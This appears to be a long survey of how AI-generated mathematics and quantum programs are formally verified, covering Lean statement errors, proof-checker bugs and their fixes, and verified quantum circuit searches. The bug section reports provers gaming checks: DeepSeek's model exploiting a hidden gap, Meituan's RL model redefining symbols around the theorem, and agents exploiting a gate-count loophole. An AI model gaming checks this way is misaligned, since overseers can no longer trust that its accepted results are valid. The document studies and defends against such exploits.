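Their simplest example is a flawed proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². ChatGPT, asked to write this argument in Lean, used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof. Anyone who took the Lean file as a check of the original argument would have been misled.

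In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma bounds the first *m* derivatives of a solution using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5 because it makes an infinite sum converge in a different way. The paper's bound on the effect of pressure also differs from the Lean version, which contains an extra quantity measuring how sharply the velocity varies in space and is proved differently. Neither difference weakens the final theorem, since Lean accepted it using the altered steps. But a reader who wants to cite the paper's stronger lemma has to check its written proof.

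OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly. Its description of the code, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, refers to formalizations of "the results presented in" the papers. If "results" means the main theorems, differences in the lemmas don't contradict the description.

A Lean proof can differ from the written proof it formalizes in a way that hides a gap in the written one. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) reports that its authors found an error in ChatGPT's written proof after Aristotle had finished the Lean version. They translated the Lean proof back into ordinary language and found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty step with one that worked. The published paper uses Aristotle's step.

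Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. A text may define a number as the smallest one with some property, and no program can always tell whether such a number exists. If it doesn't exist, Lean's usual function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0, and later theorems about the nonexistent number compile. The result rules out a translator that never fails or gives up, but it does not prevent people or programs from checking a particular paper.

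### What it costs to check a statement

The most direct remedy is to read the statement and every definition it uses. For the two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, this takes a Lean expert about a minute. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, which would take over 80 hours to read at half a minute a line. People can avoid some of this work by writing the statement themselves. For Erdős Problem 367, Alexeev wrote the final statement by hand and left the proof to Aristotle. The whole formalization took two to three hours, according to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*.

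Sanity lemmas are small facts that should follow from the definitions if the definitions are right. In the FormalMath problem above, trying to prove that 1 belongs to the second set would have exposed the error immediately. Proving that at least one object satisfies all the assumptions shows that they don't contradict each other. A person who knows the subject can choose a few such facts in minutes and leave the proofs to a prover, but the lemmas test only what that person thought to check.

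A prover can test a formal statement by searching for counterexamples and for contradictions in its assumptions. This takes computing time but almost no human time until the prover finds something. The search catches many impossible problems and some trivial ones, but not a true statement that covers only half of the question. A suspiciously short proof is another warning, as it was for Problem 124. Conversely, Buzzard considers Axiom Math's proof by far the strongest evidence that its statement of the classification of finite simple groups is right. A wrong definition of one of the groups would probably have made the theorem false.

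Independent re-formalization means having a second person or system translate the problem without seeing the first version, then proving in Lean that the two statements are equivalent. This at least doubles the work of translation, and the proof of equivalence can itself take a lot of work if the two versions use different definitions. The method can't catch a mistake in the source, since both translators would copy it, and it can miss a misreading if both translators are language models, since they may make the same one.

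Language models can reduce the reading people must do but not replace it. In the audit's test on 92 problems, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the known faults for about $7, but only 24% of its warnings were right, so a person would have to dismiss about three false alarms for every real fault. Hales lists Meta's project to translate 26 textbooks into Lean among the milestones of 2026, but the project relied mainly on AI checks. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who examined one of the books and could not find a single accurate formal statement, although Meta's paper claimed to have formalized 56% of the book's target statements.

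Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a more cautious approach. Of the benchmark's 68 open problems, 50 already had Lean statements in Google DeepMind's collection, and AI wrote the statements for the other 18. Epoch's staff reviewed the new statements but, not being Lean experts, warned of possible errors and looked for outside reviewers. Even Lean experts may not know what a problem's author intended. Feng and colleagues spent the longest on checking whether each solution was already in the literature and whether it answered the intended question, and they had to consult outside specialists.

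## Bugs in proof checkers and the repairs, 2025 to 2026

A bug in a proof checker can make it accept an invalid proof, even when the formal statement matches what its author meant. People who test Lean for such bugs try to prove `False`, a built-in statement that should have no proof, because any other statement can be proved from it.

### Which software has to work

Much of the software that produces a Lean proof can contain bugs without doing harm, because the kernel checks the result. The language model proposes a proof, and the tactics and the elaborator, which translates source code into proof terms, build a term for the kernel to check. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, calls the elaborator "untrusted by design". An attacker can bypass the elaborator by writing compiled files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad terms on its own.

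Four pieces of software do have to work:

- the kernel
- the compiler that turns the kernel's source code into machine code
- the runtime, which manages memory and large numbers while the kernel runs
- the test harness, which chooses what the kernel checks and reads the result

A program that has been proved correct still needs a sound runtime. *Who watches the watchers* describes a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which a tester exposed by feeding malformed inputs to a compression program that AI agents had proved correct.

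### False proofs that got past the harness

DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a language model that writes Lean proofs, exploited a bug outside Lean's kernel. The `apply?` tactic searches the library for a theorem that fits the current goal. In 2025 DeepSeek reported that in Lean 4.9.0 the tactic could leave a gap in a proof without the usual `sorry` warning. The file then compiled, and a scan for `sorry` found nothing.

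The finished theorem still depended on `sorryAx`, the axiom Lean uses to fill such gaps. The command `#print axioms` exposes the fault by listing every axiom a theorem depends on. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) ran this command on every accepted proof from three provers on four benchmarks. All the false proofs came from DeepSeek's model on PutnamBench, a set of 659 competition problems.

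| Method | Attempts per problem | Accepted proofs | False | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Whole proofs | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

Without tree search, quadrupling the attempts added five accepted proofs but only one real one. Tree search produced more false proofs, but with 128 attempts their share was about the same (43%, compared with 44% without it). Vamshi and Yang do not blame the search method for the false proofs. Their test environment used a Lean version older than DeepSeek's report, so a later repair to Lean could not have protected it, but listing the axioms a proof uses works on old versions too.

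A loophole does more damage when the prover is still learning. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, the LongCat team at Meituan (2026) trained a model by reinforcement learning and saw its pass rate rise sharply at around the 80th step. The harness checked that each file compiled and that the target theorem had not changed, but the model could edit everything around the theorem. For instance, redefining a symbol that the theorem uses can make the same text state something trivial.

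The team wrote a parser that compares each submission's structure with the original statement and checks for forbidden additions. They then resumed training from step 80 and compared the two models on 1,024 training problems.

| Check | Model trained with the loophole | Model trained after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 1,003 | 715 |
| Target theorem also unchanged | 999 | 702 |
| Also passes the new parser | 286 | 499 |

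The repair raised the number of valid proofs by about three-quarters. Some cheating remained, since 203 of the repaired model's proofs passed the old checks and failed the new one.

### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026 people also found bugs in the Lean kernel itself. Patrick Hulin discovered one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean released a fix on 22 July (Lean, 2026). An attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had simpler ways to make Lean accept a bad proof.

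The next bug was more serious. The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly apply one rule, which is to halve the number if it is even and otherwise triple it and add 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" that contained no `sorry`. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, accepted it.

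On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later and released a patched version the same day.

The bug concerned types that a user defines by listing the ways to build their objects. For example, a tree can be a node with a list of smaller trees attached. The kernel handles this nesting by creating an auxiliary type, but it left out any parameter that did not appear in the original type's fields and never checked it. Lean's front end does check such parameters, so the definition used in the disproof had to go straight to the kernel.

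Nanoda did check that parameter, but it had an unrelated bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported and which was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. The disproof passed a version of nanoda from before that fix because, in the place that Lean's kernel skipped, the disproof used an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. According to de Moura, Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's because its code for these types was translated from the official code.

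*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026) says that Kumar used the disproof to publicise a company built around Candle, a verified proof checker that Kumar co-wrote. It adds that anyone who reviewed the disproof could see that it cheated.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, blamed Lean's design, arguing in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Lean puts too much into its kernel. In the older design he prefers, theorems belong to a protected data type that only the rules of inference can create, so the system doesn't need to store a complete proof for a second program to check. He compares storing one to towing a spare car that also breaks down. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel missed.

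### More bugs in August and September

By 1 August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI model specialised in cybersecurity to find several more bugs in the kernel. De Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them. This partly answers Paulson, although Selsam found the bugs by looking for them, not because two kernels disagreed about someone's proof.

Selsam then reported three further ways to prove `False`. Lean's release notes for version 4.34.0 describe how other kernels fared.

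| Fault in Lean's official kernel | Result with nanoda |
|---|---|
| The kernel's answer about whether two expressions are equal could depend on earlier questions | Rejected both known exploits |
| When the kernel could not tell whether something was a proposition, it answered "no" instead of rejecting the file | Accepted the false proof |
| A 32-bit counter in the runtime could overflow and corrupt memory | Unaffected, because nanoda does not use Lean's runtime |

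The equality fault arose because the kernel, to save time, stored and combined the positive results of its equality test. Once it had found that A equals B and B equals C, it treated A and C as equal. The test sometimes fails to recognise that two expressions are equal, so if the kernel had tested A and C first, the result might have been negative. A carefully built file used this inconsistency to prove `False`.

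The August review also covered GMP, the library Lean uses for very large whole numbers. According to Lean's notes for version 4.33.1, old versions of GMP contain bugs that can cause incorrect results in rare cases. Lean's portable Linux releases had been using one of those versions.

In September the security company Trail of Bits presented a short false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* traces it to a bug in a function that extracts part of a text. For a position extremely far past the end of the text, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the original. The proof combined these two results to derive a contradiction.

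The kernel was not at fault here either. The proof used `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and adds an axiom that the result is correct. `#print axioms` listed that axiom. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch within five days.

### What each repair removes

Comparator is the recommended tool for checking an untrusted proof. It starts from a challenge, a trusted Lean file with `sorry` in the places to fill. In de Moura's example in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the challenge requires a number and a proof that it is greater than 37, and the solution supplies 38. Comparator compiles the solution in a sandbox, exports the results to a data file with no executable code, and compares that file with the challenge.

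This comparison would stop a prover from redefining the symbols in a theorem, but it would not have stopped the Collatz disproof, which survived the export. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 list five kernel changes as fixes for soundness bugs, and only two of those bugs affected comparator.

| Repair | What it removes | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a fixed challenge | Altered statements and definitions | The challenge is right, and the sandbox and kernel work |
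| A list of allowed axioms | Hidden gaps and unapproved reliance on compiled code | The kernel works |
| Several independent kernels | Bugs that only one kernel has | No proof can get past all of them |
| A kernel proved consistent (con-leche) | Programming mistakes in that kernel | The underlying set theory is consistent, and the compiler and runtime work |
| Its verified translation into Rust (con-ron) | Dependence on Lean's compiler and runtime | Rust's compiler and runtime work |

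The earlier formula for combining two verifiers assumed that their mistakes were independent, which is too optimistic for proof kernels. Programmers may copy code or make the same mistake, and an attacker can combine a different bug from each kernel in one proof. Checking proofs with another kernel still makes the attack harder, provided people keep that kernel up to date.

In October de Moura announced that Lean would ship with the checkers con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean. Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof, closely supervised by Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, some structure in set theory makes all of them true. No structure can make `False` true, so con-leche can never accept a proof of `False` if the consistency proof's assumptions hold. Con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions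 than the official kernel when checking Mathlib.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that Lean's logic, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency, so its users have to assume it. Lean's logic is consistent exactly when the standard axioms of set theory, ZFC, are consistent together with the existence of infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", which are extremely large infinities. A contradiction in these axioms would affect much more than Lean. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that Lean and this extended set theory also prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers and sets of them. Hales cites earlier translations between type theory and set theory as reassurance for mathematicians who are used to sets.

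The official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let through an invalid proof. Con-leche also runs as compiled Lean code, so it depends on Lean's compiler and runtime. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust as con-ron, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A fault in Lean's compiler or runtime is very unlikely to exist in Rust's as well, so de Moura recommends using both kernels.

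After a kernel bug is fixed, anyone can run the new kernel on a stored proof, which takes far less computing than finding the proof did. If the proof is correct, the search that produced it does not have to be repeated, whereas a search that exploited a simulator usually has to start again.

### Rare faults or a growing risk

All three of Selsam's later exploits need deliberately constructed input. According to Lean's release notes, they matter for proofs from an untrusted source, not for people who check only their own code. This supports the view that kernel bugs are a small danger in ordinary mathematics. The developers fixed the Collatz bug within an hour of the report.

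A lack of reported bugs is weak evidence of soundness when nobody has searched hard. Users reported no kernel soundness bugs in Lean 3, the previous version. In Rocq, an older proof assistant with a similar logic, people occasionally found contradictions caused by interactions between its many features. In Lean 4, people found several soundness bugs within weeks once they searched with strong AI models. After the Collatz case, de Moura wrote, "This is going to keep happening" (quoted in Openwall, 2026).

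The known exploits by provers during ordinary proof search are simpler than the kernel exploits. DeepSeek's and Meituan's models got past the harness, while the kernel exploits came from people and AI systems that were looking for bugs or trying to demonstrate them. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* points out that it is unclear whether some of OpenAI's discoveries began as cheating during training.

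Ordinary papers contain errors too, though the available comparison is rough. Xena reports that three of OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers had been retracted by 12 November because of a sign error. All three were among the roughly 400 papers without Lean code, so under 1% of that group had been retracted after about a month. This figure includes only errors that someone noticed.

Max and Thomas, who wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, have bet $256 on whether a false proof will fool experts within a year. To count, the proof must be AI-generated, pass comparator, and survive at least 48 hours after experienced Lean programmers begin discussing it. The error could be a software bug or a subtly wrong formal statement.

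Max expects this to happen because reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. Thomas also expects more bugs but thinks that exploits are too brittle to stay hidden. For example, the malformed Collatz definition, written as ordinary source code, produces an error before it reaches the kernel. He is more worried about a small exploit inside a huge proof, since language models can easily write 100 million lines.

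## Quantum experiments and circuits: from simulation to proof, 2016 to 2026

Ordinary computers can simulate small quantum experiments almost perfectly but not large quantum programs, and no quantum computer built so far could run those programs. Between 2016 and 2026, searches for quantum designs therefore moved from simulators to algebraic checks, and then to proofs in Lean.

### Qubits, gates and the cost of simulation

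A qubit is the quantum version of a bit. Its state consists of two complex numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1, and the squared size of each is the probability of reading that value. Several qubits together have one amplitude for every combination of values, so three qubits have eight, from 000 to 111, and *n* qubits have 2^*n*.

At 16 bytes per amplitude, a general 30-qubit state takes about 17 gigabytes to store, and a 50-qubit state takes about 18 petabytes. Each extra qubit doubles the memory and roughly doubles the time needed to simulate a gate, a basic operation on one or a few qubits.

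Clifford gates include the CNOT, which flips one qubit if another is 1. Ordinary computers can efficiently simulate circuits made only of Clifford gates, even with many qubits. The T gate multiplies the amplitude of each state in which its qubit is 1 by e^(iπ/4), a phase shift of 45 degrees. Clifford and T gates together can approximate any quantum computation as closely as desired. In most plans for error-corrected quantum computers, T gates use most of the computing resources, so designers try to use as few as possible.

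A quantum program would still be hard to debug on a real quantum computer. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *QEDIA* that measuring a quantum system generally changes its state, and that quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state to examine it later.

### Optical experiments

The early searches were for experiments with a few photons, which a computer can simulate easily. In 2016 Mario Krenn and colleagues at the University of Vienna introduced Melvin, a program that combined laboratory parts such as crystals, beam splitters, mirrors and holograms at random. It calculated the quantum state each arrangement would produce and kept the arrangements whose states had the desired property. It also saved useful combinations as new parts.

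One of Melvin's designs produces three photons, each with three possible levels, that always give the same result when measured (000, 111 or 222). In 2018 a Vienna team reported building an experiment based on it, after developing a brighter photon source. A state entangled in only two levels can have an overlap of at most two-thirds with the ideal state. The measured overlap was higher than that, which confirmed the design, but it was below 1 because the real state was less pure than the simulated one.

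Theseus (2021) replaced random assembly with graphs. Each detector is a dot, and each crystal that can send a pair of photons to two detectors is a line between them. An experiment counts only the runs in which every detector clicks, so each set of lines that touches every dot exactly once adds a term to the state. For example, a graph with four dots might have only four lines, with AB and CD carrying photons in level 0 and AC and BD carrying photons in level 1. The first pair of lines gives 0000 and the second gives 1111, so the experiment produces a combination of those two terms. Theseus starts with all possible lines, adjusts their weights to approach the target state, and removes unnecessary lines.

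Its successor PyTheus (2023) came with 100 designs. One of them entangles two independent photons without the already entangled pairs or the joint measurement that the usual method needs. Physicists at Nanjing University built it and reported in 2024 that it worked. The graphs that represent these designs usually leave out the extra photon pairs that real crystals sometimes emit, so a design that works well in simulation can still give a noisy result in the lab.

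Krenn's group also trained a language model to write programs that generate families of experiments. Given the target states for a few small sizes, the model writes Python code that should build an experiment for any size. As in AlphaEvolve's generalizer mode, simulation can test the code only on a few larger sizes.

In 2025 Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published gravitational-wave detector designs found by a search that used a simulator of laser interferometers. The best could observe up to 50 times the volume of space that a leading planned design could, detecting sources about 3.7 times as far away. No full-size detector based on these designs exists, so the estimated gain depends entirely on the simulator and its noise model.

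### Circuits that can be checked without simulation

Some optimizers improve a circuit by applying rules that never change what it does. For example, two identical CNOT gates in a row cancel, and two T gates in a row on one qubit equal a single Clifford gate. Quartz, a system from 2022, finds such rules by enumerating small circuits and using a solver to prove which ones are equivalent. It then searches for sequences of rules that shorten a large circuit. Like Denali, it can find only results that its rules can produce.

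AlphaTensor-Quantum, which Google DeepMind developed with academic and industry partners, adapts AlphaTensor's game to the problem of reducing T gates. Take the CCZ gate, which flips the sign of the amplitude in which three qubits *x*, *y* and *z* are all 1. CNOT gates can compute the parity of several qubits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and a T gate then adds a 45-degree turn when the parity is 1. A sign flip is a turn of 180 degrees, or four T gates' worth, and

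4*xyz* = *x* + *y* + *z* − (*x*⊕*y*) − (*x*⊕*z*) − (*y*⊕*z*) + (*x*⊕*y*⊕*z*),

where ⊕ gives the parity. The right side has seven terms, so seven T gates are enough, three of them turning the other way.

This becomes a tensor problem if each T gate adds 1 to cell (*a*, *b*, *c*) of a three-way array whenever its parity includes qubits *a*, *b* and *c*. For the CCZ gate, each cell with three different qubits totals 1, and the others total 2 or 4, which are 0 modulo 2. Two circuits of CNOT and T gates differ only by Clifford gates if their arrays match modulo 2. Using fewer T gates therefore means writing the array as a sum of fewer simple terms, one per T gate.

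The check is exact and covers every input state. For 100 qubits, it compares a million cells, whereas a simulation would need 2^100 amplitudes. It does not limit the number of Clifford gates or qubits. The method also has to remove Hadamard gates, a type of Clifford gate, before it can build the array, and removing them takes extra qubits and measurements.

The University of Amsterdam's *More efficient quantum computing through machine learning* (2025) reports that AlphaTensor-Quantum outperformed existing optimizers and matched the best human designs in several applications. For multiplication in finite fields, AlphaTensor-Quantum found a method similar to Karatsuba's fast multiplication. It could also use known shortcuts that rely on extra qubits and measurements. One such shortcut implements the CCZ gate with four T gates instead of seven.

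In *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents* (October 2026), Crichigno and Flammia applied exact checks to three other design problems. In one, the agents looked for ways to use 225 qubits to represent electrons on a grid of 225 sites. A valid representation consists of 450 strings of the symbols I, X, Y and Z. Any two strings must have different symbols, neither of them I, at an odd number of positions. A program can check all 101,025 pairs in about 23 million comparisons.

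The best representation had 37% less total weight, a measure of how much computation a simulation needs, than the standard Jordan–Wigner one, but only 11% less than the best standard representation. The agents also cut the number of swaps needed to bring qubits together on a 64-qubit grid by 73%, but a simple greedy rule had already beaten the reference design in every test.

Before the search began, each evaluator had to solve a known case, reject deliberately broken answers and, where possible, reproduce published results. These checks exposed errors in the first versions of two of the three evaluators. One would have accepted circuits that skipped a necessary clean-up step and so used only half the resources a correct circuit needs.

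AI agents improved other circuits that ordinary computers can check. Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026) describes eight design tasks with an automated evaluator and reports that some of Claude's circuits improved on the best published ones by a factor of ten or more. *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (2026) describes a search among Clifford circuits in which the verifier exhaustively checked each one for fault tolerance.

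### Proving a quantum program correct

In November 2026 a team from Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI extended the search to programs with thousands of qubits. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 4 agents wrote each program together with a Lean proof of its correctness and resource use.

The proofs use a quantum version of Hoare logic, a standard method for reasoning about programs. A claim in this logic consists of a condition on the state before the program runs and a condition on the state after. In the quantum version, a state meets a condition with some probability. The claim is true if, for every starting state, the final state is at least as likely to meet the second condition as the starting state was to meet the first.

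The Lean statement specifies that a program must carry out an operation *U* by requiring it to pass every possible test of the result at least as often as *U* would. Because the opposite of each test is also a test, the program must pass each one exactly as often as *U*, and so must act exactly like it. The scientific problems allow a small, stated error. The proof treats the operations symbolically and never lists the 2^*n* amplitudes.

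The Lean library calculates the resource count from the circuit itself. This matters because Lean will accept a correct proof about the wrong count. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Lean-QuantumAlg*, give the example of swapping two qubits with three CNOT gates. An AI agent could prove that the circuit swaps them and separately "prove" its resource count by showing that 3 = 1 + 1 + 1, without connecting the sum to the circuit. Such a proof can also omit repeated runs or count a resource-intensive subroutine as one gate.

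For each of the five problems, the researchers wrote the specification in a frozen file and left the program and proofs blank. An external verifier used comparator to check every submission against this file. Teams of agents worked separately but shared verified programs, partial proofs and notes on failed approaches in a wiki. A new program normally had to cut the cost by at least 5% to be added to the wiki. Every four hours, the teams discussed unproven ideas in an online "conference".

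In the three scientific applications, an average of 61% of the improvement came from ideas within a team, 15% from other teams' wiki entries and 24% from the conferences. These shares are approximate because one proof often combined several ideas. Shirobokov and colleagues did not run the same search without sharing, so the figures don't show how much sharing helped.

### Results on five problems

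The first problem was a version of Grover's quantum search, in which a program looks for *k* marked items in a long list and can make *m* queries at once. Across 121 combinations of *k* and *m*, the new programs needed up to 1.22 times fewer rounds to find one marked item and up to 2.57 times fewer to find them all. When the list had a single marked item, they matched the best known method but did not improve on it. The bounds hold for all sufficiently large lists, which no finite set of simulations could establish.

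In the other four problems, cost meant the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates.

| Problem | Qubits, before and after | Cost before | Cost after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine of a 25-bit number | 245, 100 | 1.08 × 10^8 | 3.70 × 10^5 | over 290 times |
| Slowing of a particle in fusion fuel | 5,650, 4,338 | 5.42 × 10^15 | 4.59 × 10^14 | 11.8 times |
| Light-driven reaction of a 47-atom molecule | 6,198, 6,033 | 4.98 × 10^15 | 6.06 × 10^14 | 8.22 times |
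| Energies of a drug-processing enzyme | 481, 333 | 1.09 × 10^12 | 4.37 × 10^11 | 2.49 times |

For the molecule and the enzyme, the researchers first improved the published designs with later techniques, which made the comparison harder for the agents. The arcsine comparison is more favorable to the agents. Shirobokov and colleagues note that a recent square-root circuit could reduce the resources the older design needs by up to a factor of three, which would leave an improvement of about 100 times. However, the older design was also less accurate than the new specification required.

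The fusion program simulates a helium nucleus passing through 218 electrons and 216 protons. Much of its efficiency gain comes from the Pauli exclusion principle, which allows at most two electrons at any point of the grid. The program replaces 1 − *n*, where *n* is the number of electrons at a point, with cos(π*n*/2), which takes less computation to apply. The two expressions are equal when *n* is 0, 1 or 2 but differ when *n* is 3, and the Lean proof includes the argument that *n* is never 3.

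### Arcsine with two verifiers

For the arcsine, the agents began with a fast test instead of a proof. The test, called kickmix, allows only a restricted set of gates. A circuit built from them that starts from one string of bits always holds just one string, possibly with a minus sign, so an ordinary computer can follow it one input at a time without storing 2^100 amplitudes.

| Stage | Verifier | Gates | T gates | Cost |
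|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | – | – | 440,576 | 107,941,120 |
| Fast search | Kickmix tests | Restricted | 4,884 | 498,168 |
| Further search | Lean proof | Restricted | 4,152 | 415,200 |
| Wider search | Lean proof | All Clifford and T gates | 3,698 | 369,800 |

The fast test alone cut the circuit cost by a factor of 217. Proving the circuits in Lean gave a further factor of 1.35, but only part of that came from the wider choice of gates. The circuit with a cost of 415,200 used only gates that kickmix could test, so the fast search had not found the best circuit those gates allowed. Allowing the other gates reduced the cost by another 11%.

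The final saving came from a lookup table. The circuit approximates the arcsine with a different quadratic formula on each of 440 intervals and looks up the coefficients. Each bit of a coefficient depends on products of bits of the interval's number. The restricted circuit uses four T gates for each product. In the new circuit, a coefficient's qubit enters a superposition of 0 and 1, accumulates the products as phase changes, and then returns to a definite value. This takes 2*r* + 2 T gates for *r* products, or 16 instead of 28 for seven products. Kickmix cannot handle the new circuit because the qubit is temporarily in superposition.

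A proof also covers more inputs than the fast test, which checks only a sample. The circuit computes the arcsine of a number that has 16,777,217 allowed values, few enough to test them all. But it adds the result to a second 25-bit number, which makes about 10^15 combinations, too many to test. Crichigno and Flammia mention an earlier circuit competition in which a search produced approximate circuits tuned to the test inputs.

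The fusion, molecule and enzyme programs had no fast test for the whole circuit, so proof in Lean was the only practical way to certify a candidate, even though each proof took far more work.

### Loopholes and assumptions in the specifications

If the enzyme problem required only the lowest energy, a circuit with no gates could pass by always returning the right number. The specification therefore requires the same program to work for every energy level within a certain range. In another case, agents exploited the way a specification counted Toffoli gates, which are built from T gates, to lower the gate count without improving the circuit. Lean could not have caught either loophole, and the researchers revised the specification in the second case.

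People still have to review the problem and the definitions it uses, but these can be a small part of the code. In the RSA-2048 attack that Zhang and colleagues formalized, about 830 of the 193,000 lines (0.43%) needed review once people had checked the shared framework.

A specification can also rule out good programs. The molecule's specification requires a correct result even from starting states that break the rules for identical electrons, to match the earlier design, so the agents could not use the exclusion principle as they had in the fusion problem. The enzyme's specification fixes one approximation of the energy formula, although better approximations had produced many recent gains in that field.

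The physical models are assumptions too. The enzyme model includes 63 electrons in 58 orbitals. Ordinary computers can now calculate its energies accurately, but it leaves out too many important effects from other orbitals for those energies to show which state of the real enzyme has the lowest energy. Lean can prove that a program solves the model's equations, but not that the equations describe the enzyme well enough.

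The molecule's program is also not fully written out. It uses more than three million rotations, and the proof shows that suitable rotations exist but does not calculate them. The earlier design had the same gap. Shirobokov and colleagues say the rotations can be computed in polynomial time, but nobody has done this for a program this long.

The resource estimates assume a machine in which Clifford gates use almost no resources and T gates run one after another. The estimates would be different for computers that run many T gates in parallel or use fewer resources to store idle qubits. The three scientific programs use fewer qubits and fewer T gates than the earlier designs, so they would still need fewer resources under any measure that depends only on those two numbers. The specifications do not yet cover error-correcting codes or the routing of qubits across a chip.

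All three scientific programs need far more resources than the first error-corrected machines are likely to have. The fusion calculation takes 500 runs that average 1.06 × 10^11 T gates each. On a machine that performed a million T gates a second, one run would take about 29 hours and the whole calculation about 20 months.

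## Does progress follow the cost of checking? Measurements from 2024 to 2026

In the arcsine search, agents found most of the savings with a fast test and wrote proofs only afterwards. In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei turned this kind of observation into a general rule. Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". The essay lists five conditions:

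- People agree on what a good solution is.
- One check takes a few seconds at most.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The score follows the true quality closely, with little noise.
- The score ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem that meets all five criteria within a few years. The word "solvable" makes this prediction hard to refute, because one can always say that an unsolved problem was not yet solvable.

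The rule mixes three claims: that cheap checking is necessary for progress, that it is sufficient, and that cheaper checks bring faster progress. It is also about training, but many of the searches in this history used a fixed model.

### A verifier made 10,000 times faster

The best evidence that a faster check helps comes from Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025). *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* applied AlphaEvolve to MAX-4-CUT, the problem of dividing the points of a network into four groups so that as many links as possible run between groups. Finding the best division is NP-hard. The paper proved that guaranteeing more than 0.987 of the best possible value is also NP-hard, lowering the previous threshold of 0.9883.

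Such proofs rely on *gadgets*, small pieces that translate a condition from one problem into another. A classic gadget translates "at least one of x, y and z is true" into ten simpler conditions, with a helper variable w:

- x; y; z; w
- not both x and y; not both y and z; not both x and z
- x or not w; y or not w; z or not w

If at least one of x, y and z is true, some choice of w satisfies seven of the ten, but if all three are false, no choice satisfies more than six. A program can confirm this by trying all 16 settings of the four variables. Each extra helper variable doubles the number of settings to check. In MAX-4-CUT, each extra variable quadruples it, because every variable has four possible values. The team's final gadget has 19 variables and so about 275 billion settings.

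For most of the gadgets in the related problem MAX-3-CUT, adding variables kept improving the results, but with a brute-force verifier the search slowed badly at 11 variables. The team therefore used AlphaEvolve to evolve the verifier too. A candidate verifier scored well if it handled many variables in an average of one second.

A wrong verifier can easily be faster than a right one, so each candidate had to give correct answers on a varied set of test networks and also pass a review by a language model. Either safeguard alone let wrong verifiers through, but the team inspected the code and found that the two together were enough to keep them out. For networks too large for brute force, verifiers from earlier in the process supplied the answers treated as correct.

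The final MAX-4-CUT verifier skips groups of settings that cannot beat the best one found so far. At 19 variables, it ran 10,000 times as fast as an optimized brute-force program. It took about a second per gadget, while brute force would have taken nearly three hours. In one second, brute force could have handled only about 12 variables. The team rechecked the gadgets by brute force after the search, so a mistake in the fast verifier could have wasted computing time but not produced a false theorem.

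Google Research calls the speed-up "the key enabler". Nobody ran the same search with the slow verifier for comparison, though at three hours per check it could hardly have made any progress.

The team sped up another check by having the search produce more information. They wanted certain highly connected networks that can be split in two with an unusually large share of the links crossing the split. Finding the best split takes exponential time, so the evolved programs had to supply a split along with each network. The verifier then only had to count the crossing links and test how well connected the network was. With this approach and a similar one for a related property, the search reached networks of up to 163 points, compared with 12 in earlier work.

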